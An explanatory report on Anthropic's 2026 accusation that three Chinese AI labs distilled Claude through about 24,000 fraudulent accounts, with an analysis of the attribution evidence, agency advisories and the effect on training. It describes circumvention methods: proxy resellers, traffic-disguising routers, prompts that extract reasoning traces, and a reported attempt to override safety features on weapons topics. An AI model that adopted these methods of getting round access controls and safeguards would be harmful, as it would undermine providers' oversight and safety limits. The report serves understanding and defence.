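# What Anthropic told Washington in February 2026 about Chinese distillation of Claude

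## Did Anthropic write to the US House in February 2026?

There is no public record of Anthropic writing to the US House of Representatives in February 2026, although people sometimes describe an accusation it made that month as a letter to the House. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the AI model Claude, made the accusation on 23 February in a public blog post with no addressee, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's answers, which they had obtained through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and presented this as a reason for the United States to keep its export controls on advanced AI chips. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which investigates strategic competition with China, did receive a document about the same practice that month, but from OpenAI, the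 rival company behind ChatGPT. Anthropic's only publicly known letter to Congress on the subject went to two senators in June.

### Background

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of prompts and trains the weaker model on the answers. The developer can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many, as the think tank CNAS (2026) explains. Much of this is routine. Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave examples in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026): Google distils its large Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Gemini Flash series, and academics distil commercial models for research, which most people in the field accept so long as the academics are not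 building a competitor. Anthropic calls the technique "widely used and legitimate". It objects to illicit distillation, which breaks the terms of the company that owns the stronger model. Anthropic also calls this a "distillation attack", which can mislead because nobody has to break into a computer. The prompts arrive through the same commercial interface that paying customers use. Anthropic counts them in exchanges, each consisting of one prompt and its answer.

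Anthropic named three companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. DeepSeek, the best known of them outside China, alarmed the American technology industry when it released its low-cost R1 model in January 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft soon claimed that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company backed by the e-commerce group Alibaba, makes the Kimi models. In January 2026 it released Kimi K2.5 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. The American firm Anysphere then built a model for its coding tool Cursor on top of K2.5, according to a letter to Anysphere from the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the CCP (2026).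 By July a newer model had put Moonshot close behind Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) ranked MiniMax with the other two among China's leading AI developers. All three have concentrated on lighter models that need less computing power than the American ones, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

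None of the three could have bought access to Claude openly. Anthropic does not sell it in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and gives national security as the reason. Chinese users get in anyway through proxy services, which are resellers that give customers access to a model through accounts the reseller controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP described vendors on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, selling such access in plain view. Claude seemed to be the product most in demand, and the top listings showed 50,000 transactions. (The committee took those numbers from an article of June 2025. Anthropic updated its regional restrictions that September, so the numbers cannot show how well the newer rules work.)

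Export controls are US rules that require a licence to send certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The ones Anthropic argued for in February cover advanced AI chips, above all Nvidia's. President Biden tightened them in 2022 and again at the end of his term, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell in China, as Tech Policy Press recounts. When the House Select Committee on the CCP described the rules in April 2026, Chinese firms could not buy Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips, but the Commerce Department had begun in January to consider licences for the older H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. No rule then stopped a Chinese firm from remotely renting the banned chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. The department also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive exports. In June 2026 it placed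 export controls on Anthropic's own newest models, Mythos and Fable, according to a news article that the Office of Rep. Liccardo posted. It had lifted them by mid-July, after Anthropic added safeguards.

### Who wrote what to whom

| Date (2026) | From | Document | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI | Memo, "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI" | House Select Committee |
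| 23 February | Anthropic | Blog post, "Detecting and preventing distillation attacks" | None |
| 10 June | Anthropic | Letter | Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren |

OpenAI released its memo publicly on 12 February. The memo focused mainly on DeepSeek. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, including third-party routers that disguised where the traffic came from, and that DeepSeek also used unauthorised resellers. According to FDD, OpenAI also described possible attempts to override ChatGPT's safety features on chemical and biological weapons.

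OpenAI's accusation covered more than one company. Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, quotes the memo at some length in his House testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026). OpenAI had seen behaviour that looked like distillation from "several major Chinese LLM providers" (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots) and from some university laboratories. It described "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". According to OpenAI, the outsiders were no longer just collecting answers to train on, but also using its models to filter training data and simulate the feedback that human graders would otherwise give. OpenAI wrote that most of the activity "appears to originate from China, and occasionally from Russia".

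OpenAI also argued that when a developer copies capabilities through distillation, the safeguards often do not carry over, which opens the way to misuse in fields such as biology and chemistry. Anthropic would make the same argument eleven days later. The Taipei Times (2026) reported OpenAI's argument together with a complaint that DeepSeek's chatbot censored answers about Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre. Mahmood quotes a modest request from OpenAI, that the government work with industry on "norms and best practices on distillation defenses". The committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, responded the same day in much stronger terms, calling the conduct "part of the CCP's playbook: steal, copy, and kill". He was reacting to OpenAI and DeepSeek, as Anthropic had not yet published anything about its own case.

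Anthropic's post of 23 February is an announcement on its website with no salutation or named recipient, so Congress received it the same way as the general public. Anthropic certainly intended policymakers to be among its readers. It called for "rapid, coordinated action among industry players, policymakers, and the global AI community", and ended by saying it was publishing the evidence for "everyone with a stake in the outcome".

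The Wall Street Journal reported the story first, on Monday 23 February. Roth (2026), in *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and other Chinese firms of using Claude*, credited the Journal's earlier report that day, and the risk-analysis firm Stratfor gives the same date in *U.S., China* (2026). The Journal's source appears to have been a blog post rather than a private document such as a letter to lawmakers. The legal-news site GigaLaw, in *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Companies of Siphoning Info from Claude*, carried what appear to be the Journal's opening lines, which attribute the accusation to "a blog post". Anthropic probably showed the Journal the post shortly before publishing it, as companies often do with announcements.

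Anthropic did write to Congress later. On 10 June, before a hearing on AI, it sent a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and the senior minority member of the Senate Banking Committee. In the letter, Anthropic made a new accusation, this time against Alibaba. A news report carried by Euronext correctly distinguished the two documents, calling the June one a letter and the earlier one "a February posting".

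### How official papers cite the two companies

The first place to look for evidence of a February letter from Anthropic to the House is the Select Committee's report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. The committee published it on 16 April 2026 and announced it in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). In a finding on distillation, the committee cites OpenAI's 12 February memo by title, as a memo to itself. In the next footnote, it cites only Anthropic's blog post for everything it reports about the Claude accounts. The committee also distinguishes the two in the body text, where it writes that Anthropic "separately disclosed" the campaigns.

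That omission is some evidence that Anthropic did not contact the committee directly, because the committee does report what companies tell it. A few lines earlier, it repeats something that OpenAI "told the Committee" about DeepSeek for an investigation in 2025. Its 72 footnotes include no letter, briefing or interview from Anthropic.

Mahmood testified to the committee on the day the report came out. He reminded members that OpenAI had delivered a memo "to this Committee", and he took his figures for the Claude campaigns from Anthropic's post. He wanted to impress on members how serious the problem was, so he would have had every reason to mention a letter from Anthropic if they had received one. Toner made the same distinction when she testified to the Senate six days later. She cited a "Letter to US House Select Committee" for OpenAI, a threat-intelligence report for Google, which had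 published its own findings on 12 February, and the blog post for Anthropic.

The 29 April letter to Anysphere is less clear. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, wrote that "multiple leading American frontier AI laboratories disclosed, both to Congress and publicly" what the three Chinese companies had done. Taken alone, that could well mean that Anthropic had gone to Congress, but the letter's first footnote cites OpenAI's memo to the House Select Committee on the CCP and, after a "see also", an Anthropic blog post. The citation therefore supports "to Congress" for OpenAI but not for Anthropic.

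### How the two could be run together

The chairmen's letter shows how easily the mistake happens, because they also merged the contents of the disclosures. They wrote that "according to those disclosures" the three laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with "American AI systems". That number comes from Anthropic and covers only Claude. A reader who skips the footnotes comes away believing that someone reported the 24,000 accounts to Congress, and could easily assume that Anthropic did so in a letter.

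OpenAI's document goes by two names, which adds to the confusion. The Select Committee calls it a memo and Toner calls it a letter, but their citations link to the same file. Mahmood uses "memo" in his text and "Letter" in his notes. Anyone who half remembers "a letter to the House about Chinese distillation in February 2026" is remembering a real document, but it was sent by OpenAI.

News coverage mentioned Anthropic and OpenAI together from the first day. Reuters, in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026), described Anthropic's blog post and its case for chip controls in one sentence, and in the next recalled that OpenAI had warned US lawmakers earlier in the month. That is accurate, but a careless summary could attribute OpenAI's warning to Anthropic as well. Some later writers were more careful. Just Security, for instance, wrote that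 OpenAI informed the House committee and that Anthropic revealed its findings, without naming a recipient for Anthropic's findings.

At least one article, ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* from late April, reports that executives of both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed distillation to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The article identifies no document, date or executive. It also credits the Foreign Affairs Committee with the April report on China's AI supply, although the sentences it quotes come from the Select Committee's report. Because it names the wrong committee both times, the article is poor evidence that Anthropic made its own disclosure to the House.

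Two genuine Anthropic documents may add to the confusion. The first is the June letter to Congress about distillation, which went to the Senate, four months after February. The second is a set of written answers that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, sent to the House Select Committee in September 2025, five months before Anthropic went public about the three companies. He was answering members' follow-up questions to his testimony before the committee earlier that year, and the committee published his answers as Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*.

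This evidence comes from public documents, so it cannot rule out a phone call to committee staff or a letter that the committee chose not to cite. Anthropic said in its February post that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and "relevant authorities", so it was in touch with some part of some government about these accounts. But nobody has produced such a letter or described one first-hand, and the House Select Committee had an obvious place to cite one and cited the blog post instead. Judging by its footnotes, the committee learned about the Claude accounts from that public post.

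## What did Anthropic say the three labs did, and how good is the evidence?

In its February post, Anthropic wrote a few paragraphs about each company, giving the number of exchanges, the skills the prompts were meant to extract, and a sentence or two on how it had traced the traffic. It did not publish the traffic itself. The case that these three companies were behind the accounts is still fairly strong, because several kinds of evidence support it and three US government agencies later named the same companies, but the exact totals are less trustworthy.

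### The three campaigns

| Company | Exchanges | Share | What the prompts sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Agentic coding, tool use and orchestration |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, computer-use agents, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning on many kinds of task, grading against rubrics, censorship-safe versions of political questions |

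(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

An "agentic" model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Orchestration means coordinating several such tools or agents. A computer-use agent operates a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, and computer vision means interpreting images. AI companies compete hardest on these skills, and Anthropic described them as the ones that most set Claude apart.

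DeepSeek's campaign was far smaller than the others, but Anthropic described it in the most detail. Part of it collected step-by-step reasoning, or "chain of thought", which gives a model in training the steps that finished answers leave out. For a maths problem, these might include the equation tried first, the mistake noticed halfway and the check at the end. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out. The result is a reconstruction that may differ from what Claude did the first time, but that hardly matters for training, which needs only steps that make sense and lead to good answers. Moonshot also targeted Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its campaign.

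By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader, having it mark work against rubrics, which are lists of criteria (one criterion for a legal summary might be that it mentions the filing deadline). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scoring is easy when a program can check the result, such as whether code passes its tests. An essay or a legal summary needs a judge, and human judges are slow and expensive. Claude was then acting as the reward model, the part of the system that scores attempts. The model in training might never be trained on a sentence Claude wrote, but it would drift towards whatever Claude marks highly. The scores are Claude's outputs, so this still counts as distillation.

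The prompts about politics are harder to interpret. Anthropic saw DeepSeek asking for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, and thought this was "likely" meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. TechInformed, a technology news site, dropped the "likely" when it reported this. Anthropic's guess, based on the content of the prompts, is sensible, but DeepSeek could also have wanted the material to test a filter.

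Anthropic described what MiniMax wanted in a single line, although MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the traffic.

### What the totals can show

The three counts add up to 16.55 million exchanges, an average of about 690 for each of the 24,000 accounts. The counts are minimums, since Anthropic wrote "over" before each, and the number of accounts is approximate.

An account with 690 exchanges is not unusual. Coding agents typically send a new request each time they read a file or run a test, so a busy programmer could reach that number within days. Anthropic based its case on the pattern across accounts rather than heavy use of individual ones. It gave an example of the kind of prompt it kept seeing, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, and conceded that this "may seem benign on its own". Ordinary customers ask about many different things and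 don't coordinate their requests, whereas Anthropic said variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times, across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

The average also hides large differences between the campaigns. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If fewer than 1,000 accounts produced all 3.4 million of Moonshot's exchanges, they averaged more than 3,400 each, about five times the overall average. The accounts behind the other two campaigns would then have averaged fewer than 600.

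Anthropic gave no start or end date for any of the campaigns, so outsiders can't tell whether MiniMax's 13 million exchanges took a month or a year. Exchanges can also range from a grading request that returns little more than a number to one step of a coding task that runs to thousands of words. MiniMax accounted for 79% of the exchanges, but its share of the text could be quite different, and neither figure measures how much its models gained.

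DeepSeek sent less than 1% of the traffic that Anthropic counted, though it came first in Anthropic's list and in many headlines.

### How Anthropic traced the accounts

Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence". It did not define the phrase, which in intelligence work usually means a well-supported judgement that could still be wrong. It cited network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, "in some cases", reports from other companies. For MiniMax, it also cited timing. Most of this evidence is better at showing that accounts worked together than at showing who directed them.

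An IP address identifies the connection a request came through. If hundreds of accounts with different names keep using the same few addresses, someone is probably running them together. If an address belongs to a company's own office or servers, it points to that company. But the three labs reached Claude through proxy services, so the address Anthropic saw would often have been the proxy service's. Anthropic did not say whether any address led directly to one of the labs.

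The infrastructure evidence has the same weakness. The accounts Anthropic linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, which means spreading work over many accounts to get more through and attract less notice. That is reasonable, but a reseller with thousands of accounts would also pay for them from the same few sources and spread its customers' requests across them. The shared payments show that the accounts were under common control, but not whether the person in control worked for DeepSeek or sold it access.

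The best evidence of identity is the request metadata, the information sent with a request besides the text of the prompt. Anthropic used it to trace the DeepSeek accounts to "specific researchers at the lab", and for Moonshot it matched the metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. A reseller's ordinary business would not produce those matches. Researchers at these companies no doubt use Claude privately, but private use would not look like repetitive requests made at high volume. Anthropic did not say which details in the metadata identified people, or how many of the exchanges included them. A few hundred requests traced to a researcher would identify the customer, but they would not prove that every other request in the same network came from that customer.

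Reports from other companies could be the most valuable evidence, because those companies see different accounts and have their own logs. Anthropic wrote that industry partners had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms, but it did not name the partners or say which of the three campaigns they had confirmed. Disclosures from OpenAI and Google that month support the general pattern but do not confirm any of Anthropic's totals. OpenAI accused DeepSeek by name in a memo, and Google reported disrupting a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models, as TechInformed noted.

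### MiniMax's switch to a new model

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Accounts that supposedly belonged to unrelated people switched to the new model together, partway through the same repetitive work. This suggests a single operator who could redirect the whole operation and wanted the newest model's behaviour enough to rework a job already in progress. The speed of the switch alone proves little, because many legitimate customers upgrade on release day. A reseller might cause a similar jump by changing the default model for all its customers, but then nearly all the traffic would probably have moved, and only about half did. The switch is good evidence of central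 control and decent evidence that the operator was collecting Claude's abilities, but it does not identify MiniMax as the operator.

Anthropic identified MiniMax from metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing of the traffic against MiniMax's public product roadmap. A match in timing is weak evidence if investigators look for it afterwards, because Chinese AI companies release models every few months and almost any burst of activity comes shortly before a launch. Before the model came out, Anthropic knew which skills the traffic targeted, so it could have produced stronger evidence by lodging a prediction with a third party about what the model would be good at. It has not mentioned doing so.

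### Resellers and the missing logs

The biggest difficulty with the totals comes from the way the companies got in, because proxy services sell to many customers besides AI labs.

*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes developers in China buying access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the normal price. It draws on a report by the think tank ChinaTalk, which relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Many of the buyers presumably just want help with their code.

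Anthropic acknowledged that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. It did not say whether those accounts are among the 24,000 in its headline figure. If they are, one reseller's network makes up more than four-fifths of that total, and an unknown number of the people using those accounts had nothing to do with DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

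Anthropic's later findings make the problem look worse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a much longer report published on 10 September, describes a case unrelated to distillation in which one account was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic also found that some accounts Alibaba used had carried requests from DeepSeek and from Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company. It therefore cannot assume that all of an account's traffic comes from one lab. It has to sort the traffic request by request, and it has not explained how it does this or how often it gets it wrong.

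Publishing the logs would settle much of this, but Anthropic has good reasons to withhold them. They would expose the private prompts of uninvolved customers and show the labs how Anthropic caught them. Anthropic could instead publish more limited evidence, as it did elsewhere in the September report for a network of fraudulent dating apps. There it listed web domains and a network address that other investigators can look up, but it listed nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. It could also let an outside auditor examine a sample of the requests in confidence.

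Some researchers doubted the framing from the start. Erik Cambria, a professor of AI at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNBC that the line between legitimate use and exploitation "is often blurry", according to TechInformed. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the think tank RAND, suggested that one reason to go public then was to build a case against Chinese companies getting more chips. Anthropic did use the accusation to make that case in the same post. Its interest in the outcome is a reason to want independent evidence, but doesn't mean the traffic was imaginary. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that experts again complained of missing proof in July, when US officials accused Moonshot of copying Claude to build Kimi K3.

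### The agencies' advisory of 8 September

In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the FBI backed the accusation and widened it. In a joint advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation, they wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024 (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development.

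They also wrote that in late 2025 MiniMax had distilled reasoning and software engineering skills from Claude and Gemini to improve its M2 model, which fits Anthropic's account of a campaign aimed at coding. They reported that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software work. Engineers who use Claude from China to write ordinary software break Anthropic's regional rules, but they are not necessarily distilling anything. If Anthropic's figure of 13 million exchanges includes such work, it overstates the distillation.

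The agencies were cautious about the Chinese state's role. They judged that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly pointed out that this does not mean the government directed them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* described a practice that Beijing tacitly encourages but does not order.

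It is hard to say how far the advisory independently confirms Anthropic's account. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies listed the models copied and the skills sought, but did not say how they knew. The skills that CyberScoop lists for Moonshot, including agentic reasoning, coding and data analysis, and computer vision, are nearly the same as those in Anthropic's February post, and Anthropic said that month that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities. But the agencies also accused StepFun, which Anthropic had not publicly accused, of distilling several Claude models, and they described copying from other American companies' models. They probably had sources besides Anthropic, but may well have relied on Anthropic for what they wrote about Claude.

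The advisory also contains details that cannot be right as written. The agencies listed twelve American models that DeepSeek had distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, too early to have drawn on either model, though it kept updating V3 and later versions could have. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had taken significant data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, but the only attempt on Fable that Anthropic described two days later was by a different company, Zhipu. These problems don't clear the three companies, but they are a reason to check the agencies' details before repeating them.

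### Anthropic's attribution to seven labs

In its own September report, Anthropic wrote that it had disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February. These were the three labs from February plus Alibaba, Zhipu (which trades abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies' advisory lists all of these except Xiaomi and SenseTime, and also includes StepFun.

| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
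|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |
| MiniMax, SenseTime | No count given | | |

The totals can't be used to rank the labs because they cover such different periods, and the daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume they were active throughout the three months. Even so, at its July rate, DeepSeek would have sent as many exchanges in about four hours as Anthropic attributed to its entire earlier campaign.

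Part of the explanation may be a practice that Anthropic had not reported in February. It accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude, showing the customers Claude's answers, and saving exchanges for training. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. That is only about 56 per account, so the volume on a single account again reveals little.

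This forwarding gives Anthropic a better kind of evidence than it had in February, because the contents of a request can show who forwarded it. One request came from an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, who thought they were using Kimi and included internal code and working credentials. If somebody types a request into Kimi and it arrives at Claude, Moonshot most likely forwarded it. A middleman could have sold Claude under Kimi's name, but dishonest resellers have a motive to sell a cheaper model under the name of a more expensive one. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cites a test by CISPA, a German research centre, in which a supposed Gemini 2.5 bought through a proxy scored 37% on a set of medical questions, against about 84% for the real one. The resellers had apparently substituted a cheaper model.

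The September report also complicates the February account of MiniMax. Anthropic wrote that MiniMax had set up a proxy service through a shell company. The service sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic inferred that the purpose was to collect customers' exchanges for training. Anthropic did not say when the service began, but if it was already running during the first campaign, some of the 13 million exchanges may have come from customers who did not know MiniMax was involved. SenseTime obtained data less directly, by buying transcripts from data vendors. A lab can train on Claude's answers this way without prompting Claude itself, so Anthropic's counts could also miss some of the distillation.

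### What the companies and the Chinese government answered

The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February post, and none of the six named in the advisory answered The Next Web's questions in September. After Anthropic's report two days later, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not reply to an inquiry outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Their silence is weak evidence either way, because an innocent company would have reason to deny the accusation, but a company that expects sanctions or a lawsuit may keep quiet on legal advice, guilty or not.

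The public response has come from the Chinese government. By the spring, its embassy in Washington had denied American accusations and told reporters that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. In July the Ministry of Commerce responded to the accusation about Kimi K3. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

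The ministry repeated both points on 9 September, the day after the advisory. It called the accusations groundless and distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that it is normal. But the ministry did not address Anthropic's objections, which are to fraudulent accounts, resellers and breaches of the ban on access from China.

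Another part of the Chinese government appears to have taken at least some of Anthropic's claims seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator is investigating the two companies for allegedly forwarding sensitive user data to Claude. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) notes that Alibaba's larger campaign is not the focus. The regulator is concerned about Chinese data reaching an American company, and opening an inquiry does not mean that it believes the accusation. But it can presumably demand the two companies' server records, which would show whether they forwarded customers' requests to Claude.

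## How much could Claude's answers have helped the Chinese models?

Anthropic's argument for chip controls rests on its claim in February that the three companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Anthropic did not say how large a part, or how it had worked this out. The claim is plausible for the skills that MiniMax and Moonshot wanted, because they collected enough of Claude's output to make a difference. It is much weaker for DeepSeek, at least on the numbers Anthropic had in February. The public evidence does not show that copying explains most of China's progress in AI.

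### How one model learns from another

Developers train a large language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text, which gives it fluency and general knowledge. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, work through hard problems and use tools. Claude's outputs are most useful in post-training, where a lab can use them as examples for its own model to imitate, as practice tasks or as grades for that model's answers.

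Imitation, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning, is the simplest of these. The lab takes a prompt and Claude's answer, and adjusts its own model to make it more likely to produce that answer, token by token. Suppose the prompt contains a program that fails a test. Claude might read the relevant file, guess at the cause, make a change and run the test again. After thousands of such examples, the lab's model learns to check its work and to phrase things as Claude does. It may also learn to call itself Claude. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, gives this training as the reason some Chinese models do so in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*.

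Imitation has limits, because the student sees only Claude's text. In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech recognition, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible output. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert's response to Anthropic's post in Interconnects, explains that companies that sell access to their models don't expose those probabilities. The student doesn't get Claude's parameters either. Toner told the Senate that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale, though it can let a developer speed up or skip parts of the work.

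The examples also show how Claude handles the situations it gets into. A weaker model will make mistakes that Claude rarely makes, so the examples will seldom show it how to recover from them. Reinforcement learning deals with this better because the weaker model learns from its own attempts.

Claude can also help with reinforcement learning by writing the tasks. According to Anthropic, one purpose of the campaigns was to generate the "tens of thousands of unique tasks" that reinforcement learning requires. The student model then attempts the tasks itself, so its training need not include any of Claude's solutions. This gives the lab tasks to train on, but the student still has to learn how to solve them. If it fails every attempt at a task, it has no success to learn from, which is why labs often begin with some imitation.

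Claude's grades pass on its judgement of what makes a good answer. But grading can only reinforce things the student model already does some of the time, and a training run needs many grades. If the software scores sixteen attempts at each task, 150,000 grades cover fewer than 10,000 tasks, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were not all grades. Lambert thought it "extremely unlikely" that DeepSeek had connected Claude to a live training run, because its access was spread over so many accounts. He later suggested that DeepSeek was either running a small experiment or getting an internal model started. If that internal model was a grader, DeepSeek could have trained it on a modest number of Claude's grades and then used it to produce the rest.

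### Counting the tokens

Assume that an average exchange contains 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges then come to 300 million tokens. DeepSeek reported that it pretrained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Claude's text would be about 0.002% of that, or one token in 49,000. (V3 is only a yardstick here, since Anthropic didn't say which model the exchanges were for.)

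The assumption matters a great deal. Lambert assumed between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens per exchange, which suits coding agents, because their requests are long.

| Company | At 2,000 tokens per exchange | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.3 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 6.8 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 26 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |

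The higher figures probably overstate how much there was to learn from. A coding agent usually resends the whole conversation at each step, so the token totals count the same text many times. The September advisory from the US agencies does not narrow the range much. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, described the scale as "billions of tokens across millions of interactions", which could fit almost any cell in the table.

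The exchanges with Claude are better compared with the data that labs use for imitation in post-training than with pretraining data. Most pretraining text is ordinary writing that teaches a model a little about everything, whereas the exchanges concentrated on a few valuable skills. Olmo 3's imitation data came to about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considered ten times as much "very reasonable". Even at 2,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax collected more than Olmo 3's entire set. Lambert concluded that the data from Moonshot's and MiniMax's campaigns could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, and that DeepSeek's would have a negligible effect.

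His view of DeepSeek dates from February and depends on the figure of 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic later attributed over 12 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, which would be about 24 billion tokens on the same low assumption about tokens per exchange.

### What 800,000 examples did for small models

DeepSeek itself had shown how much a small amount of good data can improve a model. Its January 2025 paper on R1, its new reasoning model, described using R1 to teach much smaller models. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 samples, roughly three-quarters of them worked solutions to reasoning problems, and discarded solutions that reached the wrong answer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the whole set at around 4 billion tokens, less than 0.03% of the number used to pretrain V3. DeepSeek then used the samples to fine-tune existing open-weight models, including several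 from Alibaba's Qwen series, without any reinforcement learning.

The table shows the results, along with those of two American models, leading at the time, that DeepSeek included for comparison. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, MATH is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four answer options each.

| Model | Parameters active at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
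|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Undisclosed | 16.0% | 78.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

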